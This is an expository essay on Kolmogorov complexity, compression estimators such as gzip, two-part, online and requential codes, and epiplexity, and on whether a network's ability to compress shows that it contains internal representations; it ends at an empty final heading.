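# Whether compression-based measures can show that learned systems contain representations

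## Kolmogorov complexity, compression and the meaning of representation

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and it underlies compression-based measures, which measure how few bits can describe an object. Researchers now apply these measures to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. There is a long-running dispute over whether these networks contain representations, internal states that stand for things such as the grammar of a sentence or the position of pieces on a board. Compression seems relevant to the dispute because a description can be much shorter than its object only if it exploits some pattern in that object. Whether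 exploiting a pattern amounts to representing it, or is even good evidence of representing it, depends on what one compresses and what one means by "representation".

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts on a fixed universal computer. A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory, and an ordinary programming language can serve as one. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard cases. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first n binary digits of π look random, but a short fixed program generates them, so their complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. The record of n tosses of a fair coin almost always has complexity close to n. If a biased coin lands heads nine times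 in ten, the shortest description of a long record takes about 0.47 bits per toss, because the bias allows some compression but each toss is still uncertain.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains it with a message to a friend who already has y. The more y resembles x, the less one needs to send. For example, sending a revised contract takes few bits if the recipient has the previous draft. The difference between K(x) and K(x|y) therefore measures how much y helps in describing x. The question of how much a network's internal state reveals about its input has the same form, with the state as y and the input as x.

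The value of K(x) depends on the computer used to define it, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal computers there is a constant C such that their values of K(x) differ by at most C for every string x, however long. For example, putting a Java translator written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. This program is longer than the Java program by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. But C can be large. If the translator takes a million bits, the two languages may give values of K that differ by up to a million bits for a single sentence, which makes K almost meaningless for that sentence. The same difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, which is eight billion bits.

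Few strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program outputs only one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. The same counting argument applies to every lossless code (one that lets the recipient recover the original exactly), and it implies that a code that shortens some files must lengthen others. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on Wikipedia text and used it as a compressor. It reduced a larger sample of Wikipedia to 30.9 per cent of its size, but expanded image data to 194 per cent and random data to 195.5 per cent. A large saving therefore indicates that the code fits the data, and such a fit almost never arises by chance if the code was chosen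 beforehand.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could write a second program that takes a number m, uses the first program to compute the complexity of each string in order of length, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds m. This second program consists of a fixed part and the number m, which takes only about log₂ m bits. If the fixed part takes a million bits and m is a billion, a program of little more than a million bits prints a string whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. If the fixed part is longer, a larger m gives the same contradiction. Shen describes the proof as a formal version of the Berry paradox, the puzzle about the smallest number that no twelve-word phrase can define.

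One can still bound K from above. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the original, so K cannot exceed their combined length by more than a constant. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the common compressor gzip reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the leading benchmark entry reduced it to about 97. Both figures include the size of the program. The gzip figure therefore overstated the complexity of the text more than threefold, and no general method can determine how far the figure of 97 overstates it. Computable methods such as gzip or a trained network thus only estimate K, and a file they fail to shorten may still contain patterns.

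### Why a predictor is a compressor

For neural networks, the most important estimators are predictors. Under a probability model, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. An event with a 1 in 2 chance takes 1 bit, one with a 1 in 4 chance takes 2, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance takes about 10, and one with a 99 per cent chance takes less than a fiftieth of a bit. The code length of a text is the sum of the code lengths of its symbols, so accurate predictions give a short total.

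Arithmetic coding can use a fraction of a bit for a letter, even a fiftieth, because it turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1. Delétang and colleagues work through the four-letter text AIXI, in an alphabet of A, I and X. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder keeps that interval and divides it for the second letter, using the model's probabilities for what follows an A, so I, with probability 0.6, gets the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more letters, only a narrow interval remains, and the encoder writes down a binary fraction inside it, here the seven bits 0101010. The decoder, which has the same model, finds which first-letter interval contains the number, reads off A, divides that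 interval as the encoder did, and continues to the end of the text.

The width w of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities p, and naming a point in that interval takes about −log₂ w bits. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the length of the compressed file is the sum of the −log₂ p values, plus at most 2 bits for the entire text. Training a language model minimises this same sum, called the cross-entropy loss, so a researcher can calculate the size of the compressed file from the loss without producing the file. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains this shortcut for sound recordings.

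Turning a compressor into a predictor is less reliable than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues built predictors from ordinary compressors by appending each possible next symbol to the text and giving the most probability to the symbol that lengthened the compressed file least. These predictors have performed poorly compared with language models, and Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) offer an explanation in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They prove that a good compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that alphabetically ordered texts receive codes in the same order, as in arithmetic coding. Without that property, the guarantee fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). In that case, there is a data source for which some fast compressor reaches the shortest possible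 average length, while every fast next-symbol predictor wastes a number of bits that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A compressed file may therefore contain a regularity in a form that no fast predictor can use.

### The two-part code

To decompress a file compressed with a language model, the recipient needs the model too. Strictly, then, the bits of the model's parameters should also be counted, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges before setting them aside. A two-part code includes them. The sender transmits a model M and then the data D in a code based on that model, for a total length of L(M) + L(D|M). The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen, is to choose the model that gives the shortest total. A model that merely lists the data makes L(D|M) almost zero, but L(M) is then as long as the data. A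 model that is too crude is short, but most of the data must then be spelled out in the second part. In the idealised version that Grünwald and Vitányi discuss, the model describes the string's structure and the rest of the message describes its randomness, so the size of the simplest adequate model measures how much "meaningful" information the string contains.

Including the model's length, L(M), in the total can change which compressor ranks best. Delétang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. It compressed the text to 8.9 per cent of its original size, while gzip compressed it to 32.3 per cent. But Llama 2's parameters occupy 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and including them raised its figure to 1,408.9 per cent. A network with 3.2 million parameters compressed the text to 17.0 per cent,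 or 17.7 per cent with its parameters included, which was better than both Llama 2 and gzip on the full count. The effect of model size depends on the amount of data, since the same 14 gigabytes would add only 1.4 percentage points to the figure for a terabyte of text. An online code, also called a prequential code, avoids sending the model. The sender and receiver train identical models as they go, and the sender encodes each new block of data with a model trained on the earlier blocks.

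### Five objects of measurement

So far x has mostly been a text. A learned system has at least five things whose descriptions one might try to shorten.

| Object | What the bits describe |
|---|---|
| Data | The text, images or other material that the network predicts |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards |
| Activations | The numbers that the network computes inside its layers for a given input |
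| A property given the activations | Some fact about the input, such as whether a sentence is in French, for a recipient who already has the activations |
| Input-output function | What the network returns for every possible input, whatever goes on inside |

A result about one of these does not establish a result about another. Networks that compress Wikipedia very well are themselves hard to compress with ordinary tools. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter network and reduced them only to 92.2 per cent of their original size. Hurwitz and colleagues accordingly treat compressing a learned model and learning by means of compression as fundamentally different questions. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour, as when two units in a layer are swapped along with all their connections. A short description of the activations does not imply that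 they reveal any property of the input, because activations that were the same for every input would take almost no bits to describe but would carry no information about it.

The function a network computes does not determine how the network computes it. Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table, which lists inputs with their outputs, can realise any finite function that a system with representations can. Finding a short program for a network's function therefore does not by itself show that the network works the same way.

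### Representation, global structure and access

Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" broadly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes deep networks as transforming the distribution of their data into a compact, structured representation, and presents compression as the universal principle for learning it. Many practitioners use the word even more broadly, for any state between input and output that helps cause the output. In that sense every working network contains representations, so no measurement could show otherwise.

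Yetman objects that the word then no longer picks out anything theoretically useful, and he adopts the stricter sense from cognitive science, which he defines with four conditions. Roughly, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it when producing behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed. For a driver it represents only the streets, because the driver's navigation does not depend on the ink. The claim that a network contains representations is worth disputing only in this stricter sense, and a code length gives much more direct evidence about the information a state carries than about how the network uses it.

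The patterns that a state might stand for can be local or global. A local regularity is visible within a short window of the data. In English, for example, a q almost always has a u after it. Global structure is a regularity that connects distant parts of a sequence, or many cases in a domain, so it isn't visible in any short window. For example, the closing balance on a bank statement equals the opening balance plus every entry in between, which you can't see from three neighbouring lines.

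A network has access to a structure when its outputs depend on that structure, including in cases where local regularities don't determine the answer. For example, two clerks might each have to fill in the missing closing balance on a statement. One has seen many statements and writes an amount of the usual size, with two decimal places. The other adds up the entries. If an entry near the top of the page rises by £10, only the second clerk's answer will rise by £10, so only the second clerk has access to the rule that the balance is the sum of the entries.

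Access concerns a system's output, and representation concerns the state that produces it, so we can be certain that a network has access to a structure without knowing whether it represents that structure. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. If she gets there, her arrival alone does not show how she found the way. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school.

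## How complexity is estimated in practice, and how the estimates err

No program can compute K(x) for every string x, but *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a simple procedure that approaches it from above. The procedure runs every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. It then repeats this with larger values of t. The recorded length never rises, and for any given x it eventually reaches K(x).

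But in general nobody can tell when the estimate has reached K(x), because some shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. Vitányi shows that for any number of steps and any error bound, the estimate is too high by more than that bound for infinitely many strings. There is also no computable way to approach K from below. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall a related result of Chaitin's. For a given formal system of mathematics there is a number L, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has complexity above L. So although nearly all million-bit strings have complexity close to a million bits, we cannot prove this for any particular one.

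The length of a gzip file or a short program gives only an upper bound on a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, so comparing two such estimates doesn't show which string is simpler. If gzip compresses x to 300 bytes and y to 400, K(y) may still be smaller than K(x).

With assumptions about the data, one can get more than an upper bound on K. In earlier work on clustering files by compression, Vitányi and Rudi Cilibrasi assumed that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π, and that a good compressor finds most of their regularities. In that case K is not much smaller than the length of the compressed file. Vitányi also cites a formal version, which assumes that the data come from a known class of models. The probability that the estimate is off by more than k bits then falls exponentially with k, but he notes that nobody has worked out concrete model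 classes for it.

### Gzip and three strings of a million bits

Gzip is based on LZ77, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. As Hurwitz and colleagues explain, LZ77 compressors search for stretches of data that have occurred before. When gzip finds one, it replaces the repeated bytes with a pointer, such as "go back 40 bytes and copy 12". It then applies Huffman coding, which gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. Gzip therefore exploits only repeated substrings and unequal symbol frequencies. Critics who call language models mere statistical compressors have roughly this sort of regularity in mind.

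Three strings of a million bits each, stored in files of 125,000 bytes, serve as examples here. The alternating string repeats 01 throughout. The generator string is the output of a cryptographic pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random seed, here 128 bits, into a long sequence that looks random. The coin-toss string records a million tosses of a fair coin.

Gzip reduces the alternating string to a few hundred bytes at most, since every byte is the same and one pointer can cover hundreds of them. It does not shorten the other two. Their repeats are short and accidental, and all 256 possible bytes are about equally common, so gzip stores the data as they are and adds a few bytes. Yet the generator string has a very short description. If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,128 bits, about 1 per cent of the string's length, can print the whole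 string. The coin-toss string almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits.

A more powerful compressor would not help. In the cryptographic definition that Finzi and colleagues use, a generator is secure if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. A trained network predicts in polynomial time, so it will fail on the generator string just as gzip does. Printing the string from the seed takes a moment, but finding the seed by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, at a billion billion per second, would take about ten trillion years.

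Gzip can also miss patterns that are easy to find. Suppose we toss a coin 500,000 times and write the record down twice, using one bit per toss. The resulting string has about half the complexity of a coin-toss string of the same length, because its second half repeats its first. This repetition is global structure in the sense defined earlier. But gzip usually searches only the last 32 kilobytes for repeats, and the second copy begins 62,500 bytes after the first, so gzip misses it. When a compressor fails to shorten a file, the file may be noise, or it may follow a rule that the compressor can't find.

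A large saving can also mislead if it comes from the file format. If we store the coin tosses as text, with one byte for each "0" or "1", gzip reduces the file to a small fraction of its size, but only because the file uses two of the 256 possible byte values.

### Very short strings

Gzip can't usefully estimate the complexity of a string of a dozen bits, because its header alone is longer than the string. The coding theorem method is an attempt to handle such short strings, based on a theorem of Leonid Levin's about the probability m(s) that a randomly chosen program prints s. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and m(s) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print s. Levin proved that K(s) equals −log₂ m(s) up to a constant. A string that many programs print must therefore have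 a short program, and one can hope to estimate its complexity by counting how often it appears as the output of randomly chosen programs.

*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues, 2012) counts the outputs of Turing machines, minimal abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a small table of rules. The machines moved over a grid and had four internal states and two symbols. The computation took 12 days, with some shortcuts for machines whose behaviour was predictable. About 492 billion machines halted, and they produced 1,068,618 different patterns. A pattern's estimated complexity is −log₂ of the fraction of halting machines that produce it, so a pattern produced by one in 1,024 gets 10 bits.

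Vitányi calls this method problematic, mainly because of the constant in Levin's theorem. The theorem's proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and he says that describing this machine takes much more than 100 bits. The estimates in the studies he criticises are below about 20 bits. Even in the two-dimensional experiment, no estimate can exceed 39 bits, because a pattern that only one machine produces has a share of 1 in 492 billion. An unknown term of 100 bits could reverse any comparison between estimates this small.

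Other methods share this difficulty, because the constant in the invariance theorem affects short strings in the same way. If we give a programming language a one-letter command that prints 011010011001, that string becomes one of the simplest of its length, even though the string itself has not changed.

Zenil and colleagues have evidence that their ranking is not arbitrary. They grouped strings to which their method gave the same complexity, joined each group into one long file without repeating any string, and ran an ordinary compressor on the files. The files made from strings the method rated more complex shrank less. This supports the order of the estimates where the two methods overlap, but not their values in bits. It can't support the order where no compressor works, which is where the method is most needed. Vitányi calls the approach "only suggestive", which seems fair.

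The block decomposition method extends these tables to larger objects. It cuts the object into small blocks, sums the tables' estimates for the distinct blocks, and adds log₂ n bits for each block that occurs n times, since stating a number up to n takes about log₂ n bits. The alternating string, written as a square of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, contains 62,500 identical four-by-four-bit blocks, so its total is the table's value for one block plus about 16 bits. The generator string and the coin-toss string would each contain about 40,000 different blocks, so both get a very high total and the method can't distinguish them.

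Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to network weights in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*. They point out that the tables cover only small binary blocks, such as four by four, and that larger-scale structure may not show up in them. In the earlier example of the coin record written down twice, block decomposition detects the repetition if the blocks in the two halves line up. With one extra bit between the halves, the blocks of the second copy no longer match those of the first, so the saving disappears.

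### Codes that learn from the data

A trained network can exploit many more kinds of pattern than gzip, but there are several ways to count the bits needed to describe the network itself. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares them on the task of sending image labels to a recipient who already has the images. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images with ten possible labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so all of them take 199,000 bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, so its labels take 166,000 bits.

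The obvious method is a two-part code with the weights written out in full. At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as much as the CIFAR-10 labels it is supposed to compress.

A variational code avoids giving each weight more precision than it needs. Before anyone sees the labels, the sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over plausible weights. The sender then finds a second distribution, β, concentrated on weights that predict the labels well. The code length is KL(β‖α) plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β is from α. A weight adds nothing to this term if it can take any plausible value without harming the predictions, but adds about 10 bits if it must lie within a particular thousandth of its plausible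 range.

Sending one exact set of weights drawn from β takes extra bits, but by the "bits-back" argument we can subtract them from the total message length, because they also carry a second message. The sender uses the bits of that second message to make the random draw. Once the recipient has decoded the labels, he can work out β, see which draw the sender made, and recover the second message from it.

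The online code never sends the network's weights. The sender encodes the first few labels at 3.32 bits each, and then both parties retrain the network after every block, using the same random seed so that their weights match exactly. The early blocks take more bits to encode because the network has learned little by then, and the total code length includes those extra bits.

Blier and Ollivier's results, in thousands of bits, were as follows.

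| Code | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| All weights sent at 32 bits each | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code for MNIST is more than five times as long as the online code, although both describe the same labels and variational training directly minimises the code's length. Blier and Ollivier remark that someone with only the variational figures could have concluded that the networks with the best predictions cannot compress the data. The choice of code can therefore matter more than the difference between networks that a researcher is trying to measure. Blier and Ollivier left the cause of the gap as an open problem.

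The online code has its own weakness, which statisticians call the catch-up phenomenon. A large network trained on a few examples predicts badly, sometimes worse than a uniform guess. On CIFAR-10, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks needed about 1,000 images before it encoded new labels in fewer bits than uniform guessing, and 5,000 before its total code length was also shorter. A network that eventually predicts very well can therefore still have a long code, though switching between models as more data arrives shortens it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length (2020)* applies both codes to probes, small models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations.

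These codes do give the right answer when the labels are random. Networks can memorise random labels perfectly, which looks like learning if one checks only training accuracy. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational objective, the code length settled at that of uniform guessing and the weights held no information about the labels. The counting argument shows that no code could have done better, except by luck.

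Researchers also use the length of the online code to estimate how much a network has learned, but it overstates this because it includes unpredictability in the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected length into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the gap between the network's predictions and the true distribution, added up over training. For the biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a network that has learned the bias learns almost nothing from another million tosses, but they add about 470,000 bits to the code.

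A common remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network. On a plot of prediction loss during training, the remainder is the area between the curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues use this quantity as a rough estimate but point out that it isn't a bound, because the difference between two upper bounds may be too high or too low.

Requential coding replaces the subtraction with an actual code for a network. It uses two networks, a student and a teacher that has usually trained on real data. The sender and the recipient have identical copies of the student and a shared random seed, so they can generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. Only the sender has the teacher. The sender chooses a candidate, using a method that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. Both copies of the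 student train on that text, and the process repeats. If the student's and teacher's distributions match, the first candidate is suitable and the message is a few bits. If the teacher gives high probability to a kind of text that the student produces once in a thousand tries, the number takes about 10 bits. The total length depends on how much the two distributions differ over the course of training, so it isn't inflated by the number of weights or the randomness of the data.

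Qiu and colleagues report codes that are often orders of magnitude shorter than online codes. However, they compressed the student, which predicts about as well as the teacher but is a different network. Its short description therefore does not bound the complexity of the teacher's own weights.

### Programs written by code models

All the estimators described so far look for particular kinds of pattern. A language model could instead read the string and write a program that prints it, which is much closer to the definition of K. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a benchmark. A model receives a sequence of bytes and must try to write the shortest program that prints exactly that sequence. Running the program shows whether it is correct. The length of a correct program is an upper bound on K, and the program, unlike a network's weights, expresses the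 pattern in a form that a person can read.

The natural data, mostly sequences of 128 bytes, came from Wikipedia text, human DNA and speech recordings in three formats. Yoran and colleagues also built a small programming language with functions that start a sequence (a run of increasing numbers, for example), modify it, filter it or merge it with another. They sampled random programs in this language and ran them to produce sequences known to have short descriptions. They scored each model on the share of its programs that were correct and on the length of those correct programs relative to a gzip file of the same sequence.

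GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote correct programs for 54.2 per cent of the text sequences and 44.7 per cent of the synthetic ones. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from the same year, did so for 6.5 and 33.3 per cent. The correct programs were longer on average than gzip's output. GPT-4o's were 1.94 times as long on text and 1.65 times as long on synthetic data. These scores do not show what later models can do. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of the correct programs and found that more than 95 per cent of those for natural data merely repeated the input in some form, compared with only 20 per cent of those for synthetic data. A correct program therefore shows that the model found a pattern only if the program is also short.

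Yoran and colleagues then trained their own models on up to a million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 92.5 per cent of new synthetic sequences, with programs 0.56 times as long as the gzip files. On natural data it solved at most about one sequence in a thousand. Part of its success comes from the choice of description language. They measured its programs in a code designed for their small language, in which the synthetic patterns have short descriptions, but measured the other models' Python programs after gzip compression. At 128 bytes, this choice can matter as much as it does for Zenil's patterns.

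Longer sequences helped gzip but hurt Llama. On 8-bit audio, gzip reduced 16-byte sequences to 97 per cent of their size and 128-byte sequences to 62 per cent, since a longer sequence offers more repeats. Over the same range, Llama's share of correct programs fell from 47.1 to 14.2 per cent. Many of its errors were slips such as repeating a character the wrong number of times. Such slips matter more for programs than for statistical compressors, because one wrong byte in the output makes a program useless, while one badly predicted byte adds only a few bits to the compressed size.

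### Separating structure from noise

Even an exact value of K would not measure how much structure a string has. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity (2010)* describes the shortest program for a random string as a print command followed by the string itself. The string has no pattern to exploit, so the program must include every bit, and K is as high as it can be. A page of coin tosses therefore has a higher K than a page of Shakespeare, although there is nothing in it to learn. Ideally, a measure of structure would be low for both the alternating string and the coin tosses, and high for strings in between.

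Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is one such measure. The idea is to describe x by first describing a set S that contains it, and then saying which member of S it is. The second step takes at most about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. If it really takes that many, give or take a small allowance c, then x is a typical member and S has captured all its structure. In the version that Finzi and colleagues give, the sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

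K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c.

For the coin-toss string, S can be the set of all strings of a million bits, which takes very few bits to describe. For the alternating string, S can contain that string alone, and K(S) is small because K(x) is. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, as they should. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that any particular string is one of them, because a string's sophistication can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant.

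Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, describes Charles Bennett's logical depth as the computational effort needed to unfold a compressed representation. The alternating string is shallow because its short program runs quickly, and so is the coin-toss string, whose shortest program only has to print it. A table of the best move in every chess position would probably be very deep. A short program could generate it from the rules of chess by searching every line of play, but no existing computer could finish running that program. Depth measures how long structure takes to produce but doesn't measure how much of it there is.

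The generator string shows what is unsatisfactory about sophistication for real learners. An observer with unlimited time can find the seed, and to that observer the whole string follows from a rule. A network that can't find the seed is in the same position as it would be with coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues therefore define structure relative to a time limit T. Their measure applies to a source of data X, such as the generator with a random seed, and not to a single string. Among all probability models P that run within the limit, take the one that minimises

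|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model as a program and the second term is the average cost of the data under it. This is the two-part code with a time limit. The length of the winning model is the *epiplexity* of the source, and the cost of the data under that model is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity counts the structure that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy counts whatever still looks random.

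Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and nearly constant epiplexity under any polynomial time limit.

| String | Gzip file | K | Time-bounded entropy of its source | Epiplexity of its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Tiny | Tiny | Close to zero | Low |
| Generator | Full size | At most the generator's code plus 128 bits | About a million bits | Low |
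| Coin tosses | Full size | Almost certainly about a million bits | A million bits | Low |

To find a case with high epiplexity, they trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that all update by one fixed rule, based on each cell's state and its two neighbours' states. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, the models learned it quickly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54 they kept improving during training, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so K hardly distinguishes how they transform a row.

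Higher epiplexity does not always mean a better grasp of the source. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the intermediate rows before the final one. This did not help below a certain amount of computation. Above it, the total description length and the epiplexity both fell abruptly, probably because the models had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. Models with less computation had not found the rule, so they relied on a larger stock of approximate regularities about which shapes appear and what happens when they collide, which made their descriptions longer.

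In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity from trained networks, either as the area under the loss curve or with a requential code. The first estimate is typically several times the second, but the two gave similar rankings of the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tried. By the requential estimate, more than 99 per cent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, is random detail such as exact pixel values. A collection of web text had less total information than the images but more epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues have proved only that sources exist whose epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which they acknowledge is far less than natural data seem to contain.

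The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the network has to infer which moves could have led to the position, and it gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen positions first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order leads a network to develop richer representations of the board, but their code lengths and test scores don't show what the networks' internal states represent.

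## The view that good compression requires a model of the source

Some mathematicians and AI researchers think that compression is a sign of understanding, because no system can compress rich data very well without an internal model of whatever produced them. In the strongest version of this view, understanding something is the same as having a short description of it.

### Comprehension as compression

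Gregory Chaitin defends the strong version. *Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin, 2005) begins with Leibniz's 1686 observation that some equation passes through all the points in any finite set, even if they are scattered at random. Finding a law that fits the facts is therefore an achievement only if the law is simpler than the facts.

Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a program that computes the facts. Such a program always exists, since it can just print the facts, but then it is as long as the facts themselves. For him, a theory explains the facts only if it is shorter than they are, and the more it compresses them, the better we understand them. He summarises this as "comprehension is compression". In an earlier lecture, *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he says he does not care how long the program takes to run. Ignoring running time is a large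 idealisation for any real learner, as the generator string example showed.

Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, which pays anyone who compresses a particular gigabyte of Wikipedia into a smaller file than earlier winners did. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains that intelligence is a slippery concept, but "file sizes are hard numbers". In the prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter removes twelve words from a passage about HTML and asks what it takes to restore them. A reader who knows no English can fill a few gaps by copying nearby words, but one gap is the number of types in a list, and filling it requires counting. Hutter concludes that a program that restores text as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding.

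Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, quote the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that prediction leads to compression because you don't have to store separately what you can predict. They also report an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which predicting the culprit's name at the end of a detective story requires some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the case. Sutskever infers that a system which predicts the next word well understands the reality behind the text.

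The detective story also shows a weakness in the argument. If there are eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit saves only 3 bits, while the whole novel may take several hundred thousand bits to encode. A model could therefore compress novels extremely well without ever identifying a culprit.

### Six steps from prediction to a model

One can reconstruct the argument in six steps, of which the first three are theorems and the last three are empirical claims.

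1. A model that gives the data a higher probability yields a shorter code. (Theorem)
2. The average code length is shortest when the model's probabilities equal those of the source. If the source has distribution p and the model has q, the model wastes KL(p‖q) bits on average. (Theorem)
3. If some program can compute the source's probabilities, there is an ideal predictor whose code is longer than the source's own by at most a constant, however long the data. (Theorem)
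4. In rich data such as text, local regularities provide only part of the possible saving, and much of the rest depends on facts about what the text describes. (Empirical)
5. Trained networks compress well enough to have captured a good deal of the rest. (Empirical)
6. They do this by means of an internal model of the source. (Empirical)

The ideal predictor in step 3 is due to Ray Solomonoff, and Delétang and colleagues give the short proof. Solomonoff's predictor S is a weighted average of all the predictors that one can program, and a predictor q with a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ). An average can't be smaller than one of its terms, so S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) q(x) for any data x. Taking logarithms gives

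−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ.

If a 10,000-bit program computes the source's probabilities, encoding data with S takes at most 10,000 bits more than encoding it with that program, even for a gigabyte of data. But S is not computable, and the theorem covers only S's predictions, not how a real network arrives at its own.

In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever compares a neural network to a small computer and training to a search through the programs it can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so he thinks they come closer to the ideal compressor. He admits that the analogy is loose.

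The talk also explains why compressing one kind of data might help with another. Suppose we compress two files, X and Y, together. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y. If C is the compressed length, the saving

C(X) + C(Y) − C(XY)

measures the structure that the files share. So if X is a large collection of images and Y is a list of the objects in them, learning to compress X should help to predict Y, provided that they have structure in common.

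As evidence, Sutskever cites OpenAI's 2020 work on networks that predicted images pixel by pixel. Networks that predicted pixels better also had activations from which a simple probe could identify objects more accurately. This supports step 5, at least for images, and gives some support to step 6. However, Sutskever acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain why the information should take a form that a simple probe can read.

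Hurwitz and colleagues report that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when researchers classify texts by how much space they save by compressing the texts together. This is probably because two texts joined end to end are unlike the models' training data. A network may therefore compress X and Y well separately without using what they share.

### A table and a rule

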